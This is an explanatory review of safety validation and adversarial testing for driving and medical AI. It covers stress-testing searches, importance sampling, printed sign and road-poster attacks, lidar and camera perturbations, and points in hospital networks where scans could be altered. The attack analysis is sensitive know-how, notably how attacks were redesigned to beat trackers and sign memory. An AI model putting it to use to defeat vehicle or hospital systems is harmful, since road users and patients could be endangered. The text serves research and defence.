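Q steers the search towards choices that have worked well, the square root steers it towards those it has rarely tried, and c sets the balance. In the toy example, if the sensor works at step 1, a miss at step 2 lowers the reward by about 2.2 but raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 10%, which reduces the expected penalty by about 9. The miss therefore has a higher average reward, so later iterations return to it. When disturbances can take infinitely many values, the algorithm adds new options slowly, because otherwise it would hardly ever try the same one twice.

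The ACAS X prototypes came as compiled software whose internal state the testers could not read or set. Lee and colleagues got around this by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search program can return to any point, and an engineer can reproduce a failure, by replaying the seeds from the start.

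*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. It found crashes that happened because a rule in the driving software made the car ignore anyone who was not yet on the road. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the experiment tested the search more than the car. They also replaced tree search with a neural network that chose the disturbances, and it found crashes that were more likely to occur, in fewer simulation steps.

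### Simulated rain on recorded lidar

Those tests were designed to make a vehicle crash, whereas Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, tried to make a perception system represent the traffic incorrectly. They used the 123 clear-weather scenes in the validation set of nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives cut into 20-second scenes. The system had three parts in series. A detector, PointPillars, finds vehicles in each lidar scan. A tracker, AB3DMOT, links the detections over time, and a trajectory predictor, CoverNet, forecasts where each moving vehicle will go. A small detection error can grow as it passes through the later parts.

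The disturbances came from a physics-based rain model that removes some lidar points, shifts the measured distance of others and adds false reflections from drops. The rain rates were 20, 30 or 40 mm per hour for heavy rain and 5, 10 or 15 mm per hour for light rain. The team counted a tracking failure when a vehicle's estimated position was off by more than 2 metres or the tracker lost the vehicle. It counted a prediction failure when the predictor's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle actually went. Failures that also occurred without rain were excluded.

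The team compared tree search, limited to 2,000 iterations per scene, with two alternatives. The first was random search, which drew the same number of samples from the same rain model. The second was a modified adversarial attack, which uses the detector's internal features to find the lidar points that matter most and removes them until the detector misses a vehicle.

| Search | Failures that count | Scenes with a failure |
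|---|---|---|
| Stress testing, heavy rain | Tracking or prediction | 51.2% |
| Random search, heavy rain | Tracking or prediction | 25.1% |
| Stress testing, light rain | Tracking or prediction | 31.7% |
| Random search, light rain | Tracking or prediction | 22.1% |
| Removal of critical points | Tracking or prediction | 69.1% |
| Stress testing, light rain | Prediction only | 29.3% |
| Random search, light rain | Prediction only | 21.9% |
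| Removal of critical points | Prediction only | None |

When both kinds of failure counted, every failure was in tracking, because poor detections broke the tracks before a prediction could go wrong. The attack that removes critical points did best on this measure but found no prediction failures, because it makes vehicles vanish and the system doesn't predict paths for vehicles it isn't tracking. Stress testing found subtler errors. In one scene, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulled away straight ahead. With simulated rain, the system predicted that the vehicle would turn right, across the car's path, which could make a real car brake hard unnecessarily.

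The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which a guided search of up to 2,000 tries found at least one failure, not the chance that the system fails in heavy rain. The guided search found failures in 63 scenes and random search in about 31, so at least 32 scenes failed only under the guided search. By the 3/n rule, if 2,000 random runs of a scene produce no failure, the scene's failure rate under this rain model is probably below 0.15% per run.

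On a desktop computer, stress testing took an average of 90 minutes per scene, random search took 60 and the attack took 200. Stress testing all 123 scenes one after another would therefore take nearly eight days. The two rain searches made the same number of tries, so random search could have made 50% more in 90 minutes, which would probably have narrowed the gap a little.

### Fifteen lidar points against 112

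Delecki and colleagues also tested a simpler case with one hand-picked vehicle, which was turning left and passing out of view. Each lidar point on the vehicle disappeared independently with probability θ = 0.1. Stress testing found a failure that removed only 15 points, all at one time step. The detector then got the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the predictor forecast that it would move in the opposite direction. The attack removed 112 points, some at every time step, so the system never detected the vehicle.

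If m points could disappear, the probability of one exact pattern with n points missing is θⁿ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ⁿ. For two patterns over the same m points, the ratio is

(0.1¹⁵ · 0.9ᵐ⁻¹⁵) / (0.1¹¹² · 0.9ᵐ⁻¹¹²) = 9⁹⁷ ≈ 4 × 10⁹².

For any m, each additional missing point divides a pattern's probability by nine, so the first pattern is 9⁹⁷ times as likely as the second.

This huge ratio depends heavily on the assumption that points disappear independently. If mud on the sensor's cover blocks many neighbouring points at once, losing 112 points may be hardly rarer than losing 15. The ratio also compares two exact patterns of lost points, although there may be far more ways to lose 112 points than 15. It is a sound way to rank the two failures under this model, but it doesn't show how often either kind would happen on the road.

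### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The basic reward counts a crash as a success even if the car did nothing wrong, so the most likely crash may be one in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. The search may also return that crash again and again. For each problem, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) proposed a change to the reward.

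To avoid crashes that weren't the car's fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules on safe distances and proper braking. A crash counted only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run. The car was not at fault in the most common type of crash found with the basic reward, but in most crashes found with the new reward, it had broken the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Fault under these rules depends on the car's own response, so hitting a jaywalker without braking, as in Tempe, could still count against it.

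To avoid finding similar failures repeatedly, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. They tested this in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within half a metre of another road user counted as a failure. The basic search returned 25 failures, all with a pedestrian moving too close to a car. With the bonus, the search returned 15 failures of this kind, four in which the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed too closely.

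Both changes make the results more useful to engineers, but the search is no longer purely for the most likely failure, and the tester has to decide how a reasonable car should behave. Lee and colleagues filter out unavoidable crashes in another way. They run two versions of a system side by side and reward disturbances that make only the new version fail. This would suit a manufacturer checking a software update.

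### From a directed search to a failure rate

In the toy example, the most likely crash has a probability of 0.81%, but the car crashes in 2.8% of runs because eight different sequences lead to a crash. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Stress testing does the first two, but a company that wants to know whether its cars are safe enough also needs the third.

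Plain random simulation needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a failure rate p with a relative error of ε, according to *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). For a failure rate of one in a million and an error of 10%, this comes to 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. The estimate from N runs is

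(1/N) · Σ 1[xᵢ fails] · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

The term 1[xᵢ fails] equals 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight p/q reduces the influence of runs that q produces more often than p does.

Suppose the tester in the toy example raises the chance of a miss from 0.1 to 0.5. All 16 sequences now have the same probability, 0.0625, and half of them crash. Each of the three crashes with two misses has a weight of 0.0081/0.0625 = 0.1296. Each of the four with three misses has a weight of 0.0144, and the one with four misses has a weight of 0.0016. If each sequence comes up once, the weights of the crashes add up to 0.448. Dividing by 16 gives 0.028, which is the correct crash rate of 2.8%.

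The best possible sampling distribution q would produce only failures, in proportion to their natural probabilities, but constructing it exactly would require already knowing the failure rate. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. This method simulates a batch of drives, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts q towards them and repeats. In a highway simulation, it produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling. That gain is useful, but small if the failure rate is one in a million.

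A poorly chosen q can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose a search finds the crash with misses at steps 1 and 2, and the tester forces these misses in every run and leaves the other steps to chance. Every run crashes and has a weight of 0.01, so the estimate is exactly 1% regardless of the number of runs. The true rate is 2.8%, but the tester cannot detect the mistake from the results. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies this lack of coverage as a way importance sampling can fail. A simple precaution is to draw half of the runs from the natural distribution p, so that every kind of failure can occur and no weight can exceed 2.

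### Generative models that sample many failures

A good q has to cover many kinds of failure, but stress testing tends to find only one. Recent work therefore trains generative models to produce the whole range. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances instead of images. The method simulates a batch of disturbances and records how close each came to causing a failure. It trains the diffusion model on those that came closest, generates a new batch, and repeats this with a stricter threshold until the disturbances cause failures.

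To check the results, the team needed a large sample of natural failures. For a simulated lunar lander with a failure rate of 5.6 in 10 million, collecting one took two billion simulations, or 520 days on a single processor core. The method that made the lander fail most often missed most of these natural failures. Stress testing caused a failure in 91% of runs, against 67% for the diffusion model, but only 3% of the natural failures had a close match among those it produced, against 88% for the diffusion model.

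*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applied a similar approach to sensor errors at a traffic intersection. The diffusion model covered the natural failures better than the cross-entropy method in all but one scenario. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a simulated car used generated failures as it drove to choose actions that would be safe despite sensor errors. The car had fewer failures and delays than it did with a simple baseline controller.

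Most of these experiments used simple driving software, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the program adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. Random sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts the collision rate below 0.15% by the 3/n rule. Stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion method in about 3%. The last two percentages measure how often each search succeeded, not how often the truck would crash. Computing cost about 2 cents per collision with stress testing and 52 cents with the diffusion method.

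Stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but its collisions were much less likely than those from the diffusion method, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491. Maximising the reward would yield the most likely collision, but a learning algorithm with limited training may not reach the maximum. Here, the algorithm pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision, although only errors to the left helped to cause one. Of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the team classed four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and the other five as failures of the planner.

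Generative models can also alter camera images. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a tool that changes a simulated car's camera images while the car drives. The tool can add rain, blur or lens droplets, or use neural networks to restyle the whole scene. An evolutionary search combines these effects with different road layouts. Three people strengthened each effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, then set its maximum just below that point. It is therefore reasonable to expect the car to cope, but the tool has no probability model, so it can't rank the failures by likelihood.

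### Do simulated failures carry over to the road?

A search can only be as realistic as its disturbance model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average and don't react to the car, which they acknowledge is a simplification. O'Kelly and colleagues learned the behaviour of other drivers from recorded highway traffic, but such recordings don't show how people respond to self-driving cars. If real drivers behave differently from the model, the estimated crash rate will be wrong even with perfect sampling.

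Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor noise rather than measuring it. They used random errors that grow with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and treated this as the most that a safety requirement would permit. They argue that a truck with sensors that meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That seems plausible for the size of the errors but not for how long they last. Their model treats errors at different time steps as independent, so the chance of ten errors in a row of more than two standard deviations in the same direction is about 4 in 10¹⁷. If a perception model repeats a mistake for as long as the same confusing object is in view, the chance could be close to that of a single such error, about 2%. A truck whose sensors meet a limit on the size of their errors could therefore still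 be more dangerous than the simulated one.

The simulator also limits what a test can show. Delecki and colleagues added rain to real lidar recordings, so the streets and vehicles were realistic. But a recording can't respond to the car, so the test couldn't show whether a wrong prediction would have led to dangerous braking. Warner and colleagues let the truck respond, but they drew the perception errors from a formula and so did not test a perception model. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated the whole chain from images to steering, so their test covered both perception and the vehicle's response. But the perception model received computer-generated images and might make different mistakes with a real camera.

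*VP-AutoTest: A Virtual-Physical Fusion Autonomous Driving Testing Platform* (2025) describes a platform that tests a physical car on a test field, surrounded by physical or simulated vehicles. An algorithm makes these vehicles more aggressive as long as the car copes well. Unlike a full simulation, the platform tests the car with real brakes and steering. It improves perception testing less, because a real camera can't see a simulated vehicle unless the tester adds it to the car's data.

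Warner and colleagues say that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality. Delecki and colleagues used only clear-weather recordings in their rain study, so they could not compare the system's errors in simulated rain with its errors in real rain. Lidar recordings from real rain of a known intensity would allow that comparison. A single failure is easier to confirm than a failure rate. An engineer can recreate the conditions on a test track and see whether the car fails, but a rate is correct only if the simulation gets both the failures and the frequency of their causes right.

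## What has worst-case testing found in driving?

Most researchers who attack driving systems test one perception model at a time, on recorded images or lidar scans, and count its errors. Both camera and lidar models have proved vulnerable by this measure. Far fewer researchers have checked whether the errors make a car drive dangerously, and their results are much more mixed.

### Printed patterns on signs and roads

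Researchers have attacked stop-sign detectors with printed patterns since at least 2017. A hiding attack makes a model miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there. The perturbation set for a hiding attack is usually a sticker, meaning the attacker may print any pattern within a fixed area of the sign but can't change anything else in the picture.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed signs from three such attacks. They filmed the signs along a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the video through four object detectors. Averaged over all distances, the attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector.

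The 71% overstates the sticker's effect. The detector, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, and the average counts those misses as successes for the attack. By the same count, a sign without a sticker would have a "success rate" of about 66%, so the sticker added only about 5 percentage points. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) object to this way of counting in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. When they calculate attack success rates, they leave out objects that the model already misses on clean data.

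Printed patterns can also make a detector report obstacles that aren't there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, He and colleagues, describes AdvRoad, an attack on detectors that locate vehicles in space from ordinary camera images. The perturbation set consists of flat posters, 2 by 4 metres, that lie on the road 7 to 10 metres from the car and must look like road surface. The team trained an image generator to fool both the detector and a second network, which had learned to tell the posters from aerial photographs of real roads.

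An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. In 2,000 digital attempts on each of six detectors, AdvRoad's road-like posters had success rates between 37% and 63%, compared with less than 2% without a poster. A poster showing a photograph of a real vehicle succeeded in 6% to 45% of attempts, so some of this weakness can be found without adversarial search. Making the poster look like road weakens the attack. An earlier, garish poster that didn't have to look like road succeeded in 91% of attempts on a detector where AdvRoad succeeded in 63%.

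The team also printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it on a detector they had trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 49% of attempts in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. Wang, He and colleagues call an error rate above 40% catastrophic for a self-driving system, but they did not test such a system. They also point out that a self-driving system would probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. The 49% success rate could mean that the false vehicle stays in view for seconds, which might make a car brake, or that it flickers on and off, which a car might ignore.

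### Interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the camera instead of the scene. Electromagnetic signals injected into the camera's circuits can make it lose rows of the image, which leaves coloured strips. Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025), simulated these strips on road photographs from a set of 10,000. They used up to 6 strips for a mild attack, 7 to 12 for a moderate one and 13 to 20 for a severe one.

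One study tested three models that detect vehicles and outline the drivable part of the road. It measured detection by average precision, which falls when a model misses objects or reports false ones. Average precision fell by 8% to 22% under mild attacks, depending on the weather, time of day and type of road, and by 56% to 71% under severe ones. Losses were largest on highways at every attack level. The outlines of the drivable area lost less accuracy, 11% to 14% under severe attacks, but in some images the models marked the oncoming lane as drivable.

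Liao and colleagues do not describe searching for the most damaging strip positions, so this was not an adaptive test. Such a search could only find equal or larger losses. They checked the simulation against 300 images with real interference and found no statistically significant difference in how much accuracy twelve detectors lost. This is encouraging, but a test with so few detectors could easily miss a moderate difference, and the images came from a general photo collection rather than a road.

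### Added, shifted and missing lidar points

Chandorkar and colleagues attacked four lidar detectors, two older and two recent. PointPillars and PillarNeSt divide the space around the car into vertical columns, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D divide it into small boxes. The researchers used three white-box attacks, which respectively added, shifted and removed points in the scan, and a black-box search for damaging changes. The table shows how much average precision each detector lost for cars in the nuScenes recordings.

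| Detector | Clean score, all classes | Points added | Points shifted | Points removed | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (columns, older) | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| PillarNeSt (columns, recent) | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| CenterPoint (boxes, older) | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% | 15.1% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (boxes, recent) | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% | 20.6% | 0.3% |

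No detector was the most robust against every attack. Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that detectors with columns are more robust than those with boxes holds only for shifted points. When points were added, PointPillars, which uses columns, did far worse than either detector with boxes. A manufacturer choosing between these models would first have to decide which changes to a scan are realistic.

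Clean scores also predict robustness poorly. FocalFormer3D had the best clean score, but shifting points reduced its precision on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists by 81.5%. Objects within 20 metres were about as vulnerable to this attack as those farther away, which is worrying because a car has the least time to recover from an error about a nearby object.

The black-box attack rarely lowered any detector's performance by more than 2.6%, which Chandorkar and colleagues interpret as strong robustness against black-box attacks. That seems too generous, because the white-box results prove that damaging changes exist, so the small losses may only mean that this search is bad at finding them.

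All of these attacks changed the recorded data directly. Producing the same changes on a road is harder. Wang, He and colleagues note that it typically takes equipment such as laser diodes or industrial 3D printers, and give this as a reason to study posters instead.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues used the detection rates from their stop-sign videos in a driving simulator to test whether the errors affect how a car drives. The simulated car had a tracker as well as planning and control software from existing driving systems. For each stretch of road, the simulator randomly discarded correct detections at the rate measured in the videos. The team ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. At speeds where the car stopped properly for an unaltered sign, none of the attacks made it run the sign.

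An attack on a stop sign causes a violation only if it keeps the sign out of the car's tracker until the car is too close to stop. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Under hard braking of 6 m/s², this is about 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. One attack on the detector YOLOv3 still let it find the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker already had the sign and later misses came too late to cause a violation.

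Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle, making two changes. First, they changed how the optimisation samples the sign's size in the image. Earlier attacks sampled sizes evenly, while the redesigned attack samples each size in proportion to how often a moving car's camera would record it. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D wide in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records about four times as many frames with the sign near 20 pixels wide as near 40.

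The second change limits the optimisation to the critical range, from the braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign. The table shows the effect on the attack against YOLOv2 at 25 mph.

| Version of the attack | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical range | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Realistic sizes only | 74.2% | 54.7% | 9 of 10 |
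| Critical range only | 78.6% | 67.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 10 of 10 |

The first change alone raised the violation rate from zero to 90% but the usual model-level score by only three points, so a developer watching that score would hardly have noticed the difference. Across all the attacks and speeds compared, the two changes together raised the violation rate from zero to about 70%. The lowest rate was 10%, for an attack on YOLOv5 at 25 mph, and even that required an additional adjustment.

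So the first test found no violations because its attacks were not fitted to the car, and it did not show that the car was safe. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of image defences, where evaluators reused an old attack without fitting it to the new target. A tracker and brakes are not meant as defences, but they act as defences, so a worst-case test has to account for them.

The original attacks also caused some failures under other conditions. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two braking rates. It caused violations in 18% of runs on average, compared with 98% for the redesigned version. All of the original attack's violations occurred at the gentler braking rate, 3.4 m/s². At that rate the car needs 36 metres to stop, and the attack hid the sign almost completely beyond 30 metres. In a separate test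 with pedestrians, an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version in 82%.

The simulator's random misses may also have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, the chance that six particular frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. On a real road, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses probably come in streaks, and the chance of missing all six could be much closer to 60%. Detections would also come in streaks, which helps a tracker start tracking the sign, so the net effect is hard to predict.

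### Stop signs and speed limits in four commercial cars

Testers can't inspect the components of a commercial car as they can those of a simulated one. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the US. They withheld the names of the affected models under an agreement with the manufacturers.

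The team reproduced three published hiding attacks and built each on two public detectors, which gave six versions. These were transfer attacks, so the researchers needed no access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five functions to test and 30 combinations of function and attack. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, and did not measure whether the car braked.

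The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average was 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tried them on other research models. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, where two of the six attacks worked. The published success rates did not predict which ones. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that worked.

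Three runs give little evidence about any one combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of such tests, and one that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row just as often. The 84 failures in 84 runs across the 28 combinations are stronger evidence, because they would be very unlikely if the attacks often worked on these cars.

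The result also depends on how successes are counted. The worst-case rule counts a function as defeated if any of the attacks on it works. By that rule, the team defeated one of the five functions, or 20%. This number is probably more useful to a manufacturer, because the other cars' resistance does not protect the owner of the vulnerable car.

### Spatial memorisation

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some of the cars store signs by location. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and cleared it from memory only after passing that spot. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object from memory within three seconds.

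The researchers call this spatial memorisation. It makes hiding attacks harder, because the car's system stores a sign after detecting it just once on the approach. It makes appearing attacks easier for the same reason, since the model has to misdetect the false sign only once.

Suppose the approach contains m moments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each one independently with probability f. Then

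chance of hiding a sign = fᵐ, and chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 0.9 and ten moments, a hiding attack works 35% of the time, while an appearing attack fails once in ten billion attempts. The usual model-level score would be 90% for both attacks.

In practice f changes with distance, so Wang, Xie and colleagues split the approach into n stretches and measure a success rate for each. If d is the distance at which the model normally detects the sign, v the speed and t the time needed to memorise it, there are d/vt moments in total and d/nvt in each stretch. Their two metrics are

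SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/nvt) for hiding attacks, and SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt) for appearing attacks,

where Π multiplies over all n stretches. If an attack always fails in one of two stretches and always succeeds in the other, its average is 50%. But SysHA is then 0% and SysAA is 100%.

The team applied the metrics to white-box versions of the three hiding attacks, using printed signs and research models. The attacks' average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. The metrics also reversed the ranking of a hiding attack and an appearing attack published by the same research group. In white-box tests, the hiding attack fooled the model about three times as often per frame, but with memory taken into account, the appearing attack was almost twice as successful, at 88% against 45%.

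These formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is doubtful for the same reason as before. If the same sticker in the same light either works throughout an approach or not at all, a hiding attack with f = 0.9 succeeds in 90% of approaches, however good the car's memory is. For ten moments, the true success rate should be between 35% and 90%.

SysHA may understate the danger in another way. It counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, even from 5 metres away. At 25 mph, a car needs about 10 metres to stop with hard braking, so first detecting the sign at 5 metres is too late. The metric suits a system that only displays the sign on the dashboard, but it is too lenient for a car that has to stop by itself.

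Spatial memorisation can't be the whole explanation for the failed attacks on commercial cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call it only a potential major factor. The attacks may also have failed to transfer because the cars' models differ too much from the public ones.

### What a failed transfer attack leaves open

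The 6.67% in this test comes from attacks by someone who knew nothing about the cars and got no feedback from them, so it doesn't estimate how well a more capable attacker would do. A more determined attacker could buy the same car, try dozens of patterns on it in private and keep the best. A thief or an insider might obtain the perception model and attack it directly.

No one had designed the three attacks to overcome spatial memorisation either. They maximise average success, but SysHA is a mathematical product, so a low success rate over one stretch of the approach can sharply reduce the whole score. The white-box attack that fell from 57% to 7% worked in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. An adaptive attacker would give up some success at long range to improve the weakest stretch. It is unknown whether that would be enough, but the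 simulated stop-sign tests show how much such a redesign can achieve.

The researchers chose the low speed for safety, but it may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes over 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and f is 0.9, the researchers' formula gives a hiding attack a 24% chance of success at 5 mph and a 79% chance at 30 mph.

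Finally, the study tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars and left out appearing attacks, which its analysis suggests are much easier. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a stranger with a published sticker design will usually fail to hide a sign from a popular car, but the results don't show that the cars would withstand an adaptive attack. The manufacturers are in the best position to run one, because they have white-box access to their own models and know exactly how the cars' memory works.

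### Attacks on the whole driving system

In some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, one network turns sensor data into steering and braking or a planned path, so there is no separate detector whose errors a tester could count. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. Both combine cameras with other sensors such as lidar. The attacks affected only the cameras, so the tests also show how much the intact sensors help.

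The test was closed-loop, meaning that each system's steering changed what its sensors received next. Each system drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. Its driving score is the percentage of the route it completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. One attack imitated sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture.

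| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

When every camera frame was blurred, both systems left their lane and eventually got stuck against an obstacle, even though their other sensors were intact. Interfuser performed better under occasional blur, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a built-in safety controller that restricts what the network may do. Even without an attack, the same controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time, which is why its baseline score was only 74.2.

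Of the other two attacks, one added small pixel changes that suggest ghost objects, and the other added coloured strips like those that Liao and colleagues studied. Stronger attacks did not consistently lower scores more. With the heaviest strips, Transfuser scored 0.3 when they appeared in every frame, 100 in every fourth frame and 21.6 in every eleventh. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 under several of the attacks, higher than its score without an attack.

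Chance probably explains much of this. Many of the scores are exactly what a single drive would produce, such as 60 for a completed route with one collision, or 42 for one with a collision and a run red light. If each score comes from one drive, a single unlucky encounter could lower it by 40 points, and small differences between attacks mean little. The near-zero scores under continuous blur are harder to attribute to chance, because both systems had them. But they come from one route in one simulated town. The blur was also plainly visible, so this perturbation set is much larger than one that changes each pixel by only a few brightness levels.

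*ReasonBreak* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of an attack from ordinary variation. It tests driving models that take in images and language and produce both reasoning and actions. Even without an attack, such a model never drives a simulated route in quite the same way twice, so *ReasonBreak* subtracts this normal drift from the deviation measured under attack. An attack counts as successful only if the average excess stays above a threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps, which excludes brief steering changes. Sahu and colleagues' tests would be easier to interpret if they repeated the drives and applied a similar rule.

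Open-loop tests, in which a model processes a fixed recording, are easier to run but leave out the consequences of the model's actions. *UniAda* (2026) used 14 videos to test attacks designed to make three end-to-end systems steer right and accelerate at the same time. On simulated scenes, one of the systems had an average steering error of 25.6 degrees and an average speed error of 19.6 km/h. An error of this size would be alarming if it lasted, but an open-loop test can't show whether the system would correct itself a moment later or leave the road.

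A closed-loop test can also change the traffic without attacking the sensor data. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) presents a platform that starts from more than 500 real driving segments and makes other vehicles cut in, brake suddenly or merge at bad moments. It generates realistic camera images of the changed scenes and feeds them to end-to-end systems, whose driving scores dropped notably. A system might fail only because the generated images look artificial, so the platform's developers ran a driving model on both generated and real images and compared what it perceived. Even with perfect images, bad planning could lower the score as easily as bad perception. An engineer could tell the two apart by repeating the drive with the true positions of all vehicles in place of the system's own estimates, but a purely end-to-end network may not accept such positions.

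## What has worst-case testing found in medical diagnosis?

Most attacks on medical models change digital images directly, because a scan is already a computer file when a model reads it. Anyone who can edit the file can set each pixel exactly, so these attacks are realistic in a hospital as long as the attacker can get access to the file. The same method would be much less realistic in a test of a car, where a sticker on a stop sign has to work at changing distances, in changing light and in front of a moving camera.

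### Where someone could alter a scan

A CT, MRI or X-ray machine saves each scan in DICOM, a standard file format, and sends it over the hospital's network to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores it. A diagnostic model typically takes the scan from there and returns a label, a score or an outline. A radiologist opens the same scan at a workstation.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, describe three ways into this network: the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi and physical access to the equipment. The entry point determines which scans an attacker can change and whether the radiologist also sees the altered version. An attacker who controls one scanner's connection can change only that scanner's images, while one inside the archive's server can change every stored scan. Altering the archived file affects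 both the model and the radiologist, but the radiologist still sees the original if the attacker intercepts only the model's copy.

Many medical image archives have been poorly protected. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) cites an investigation that found over 45 million medical images on more than 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could view them without hacking tools. This figure doesn't measure how many scans an attacker could have altered, because being able to view a file does not mean being able to replace it.

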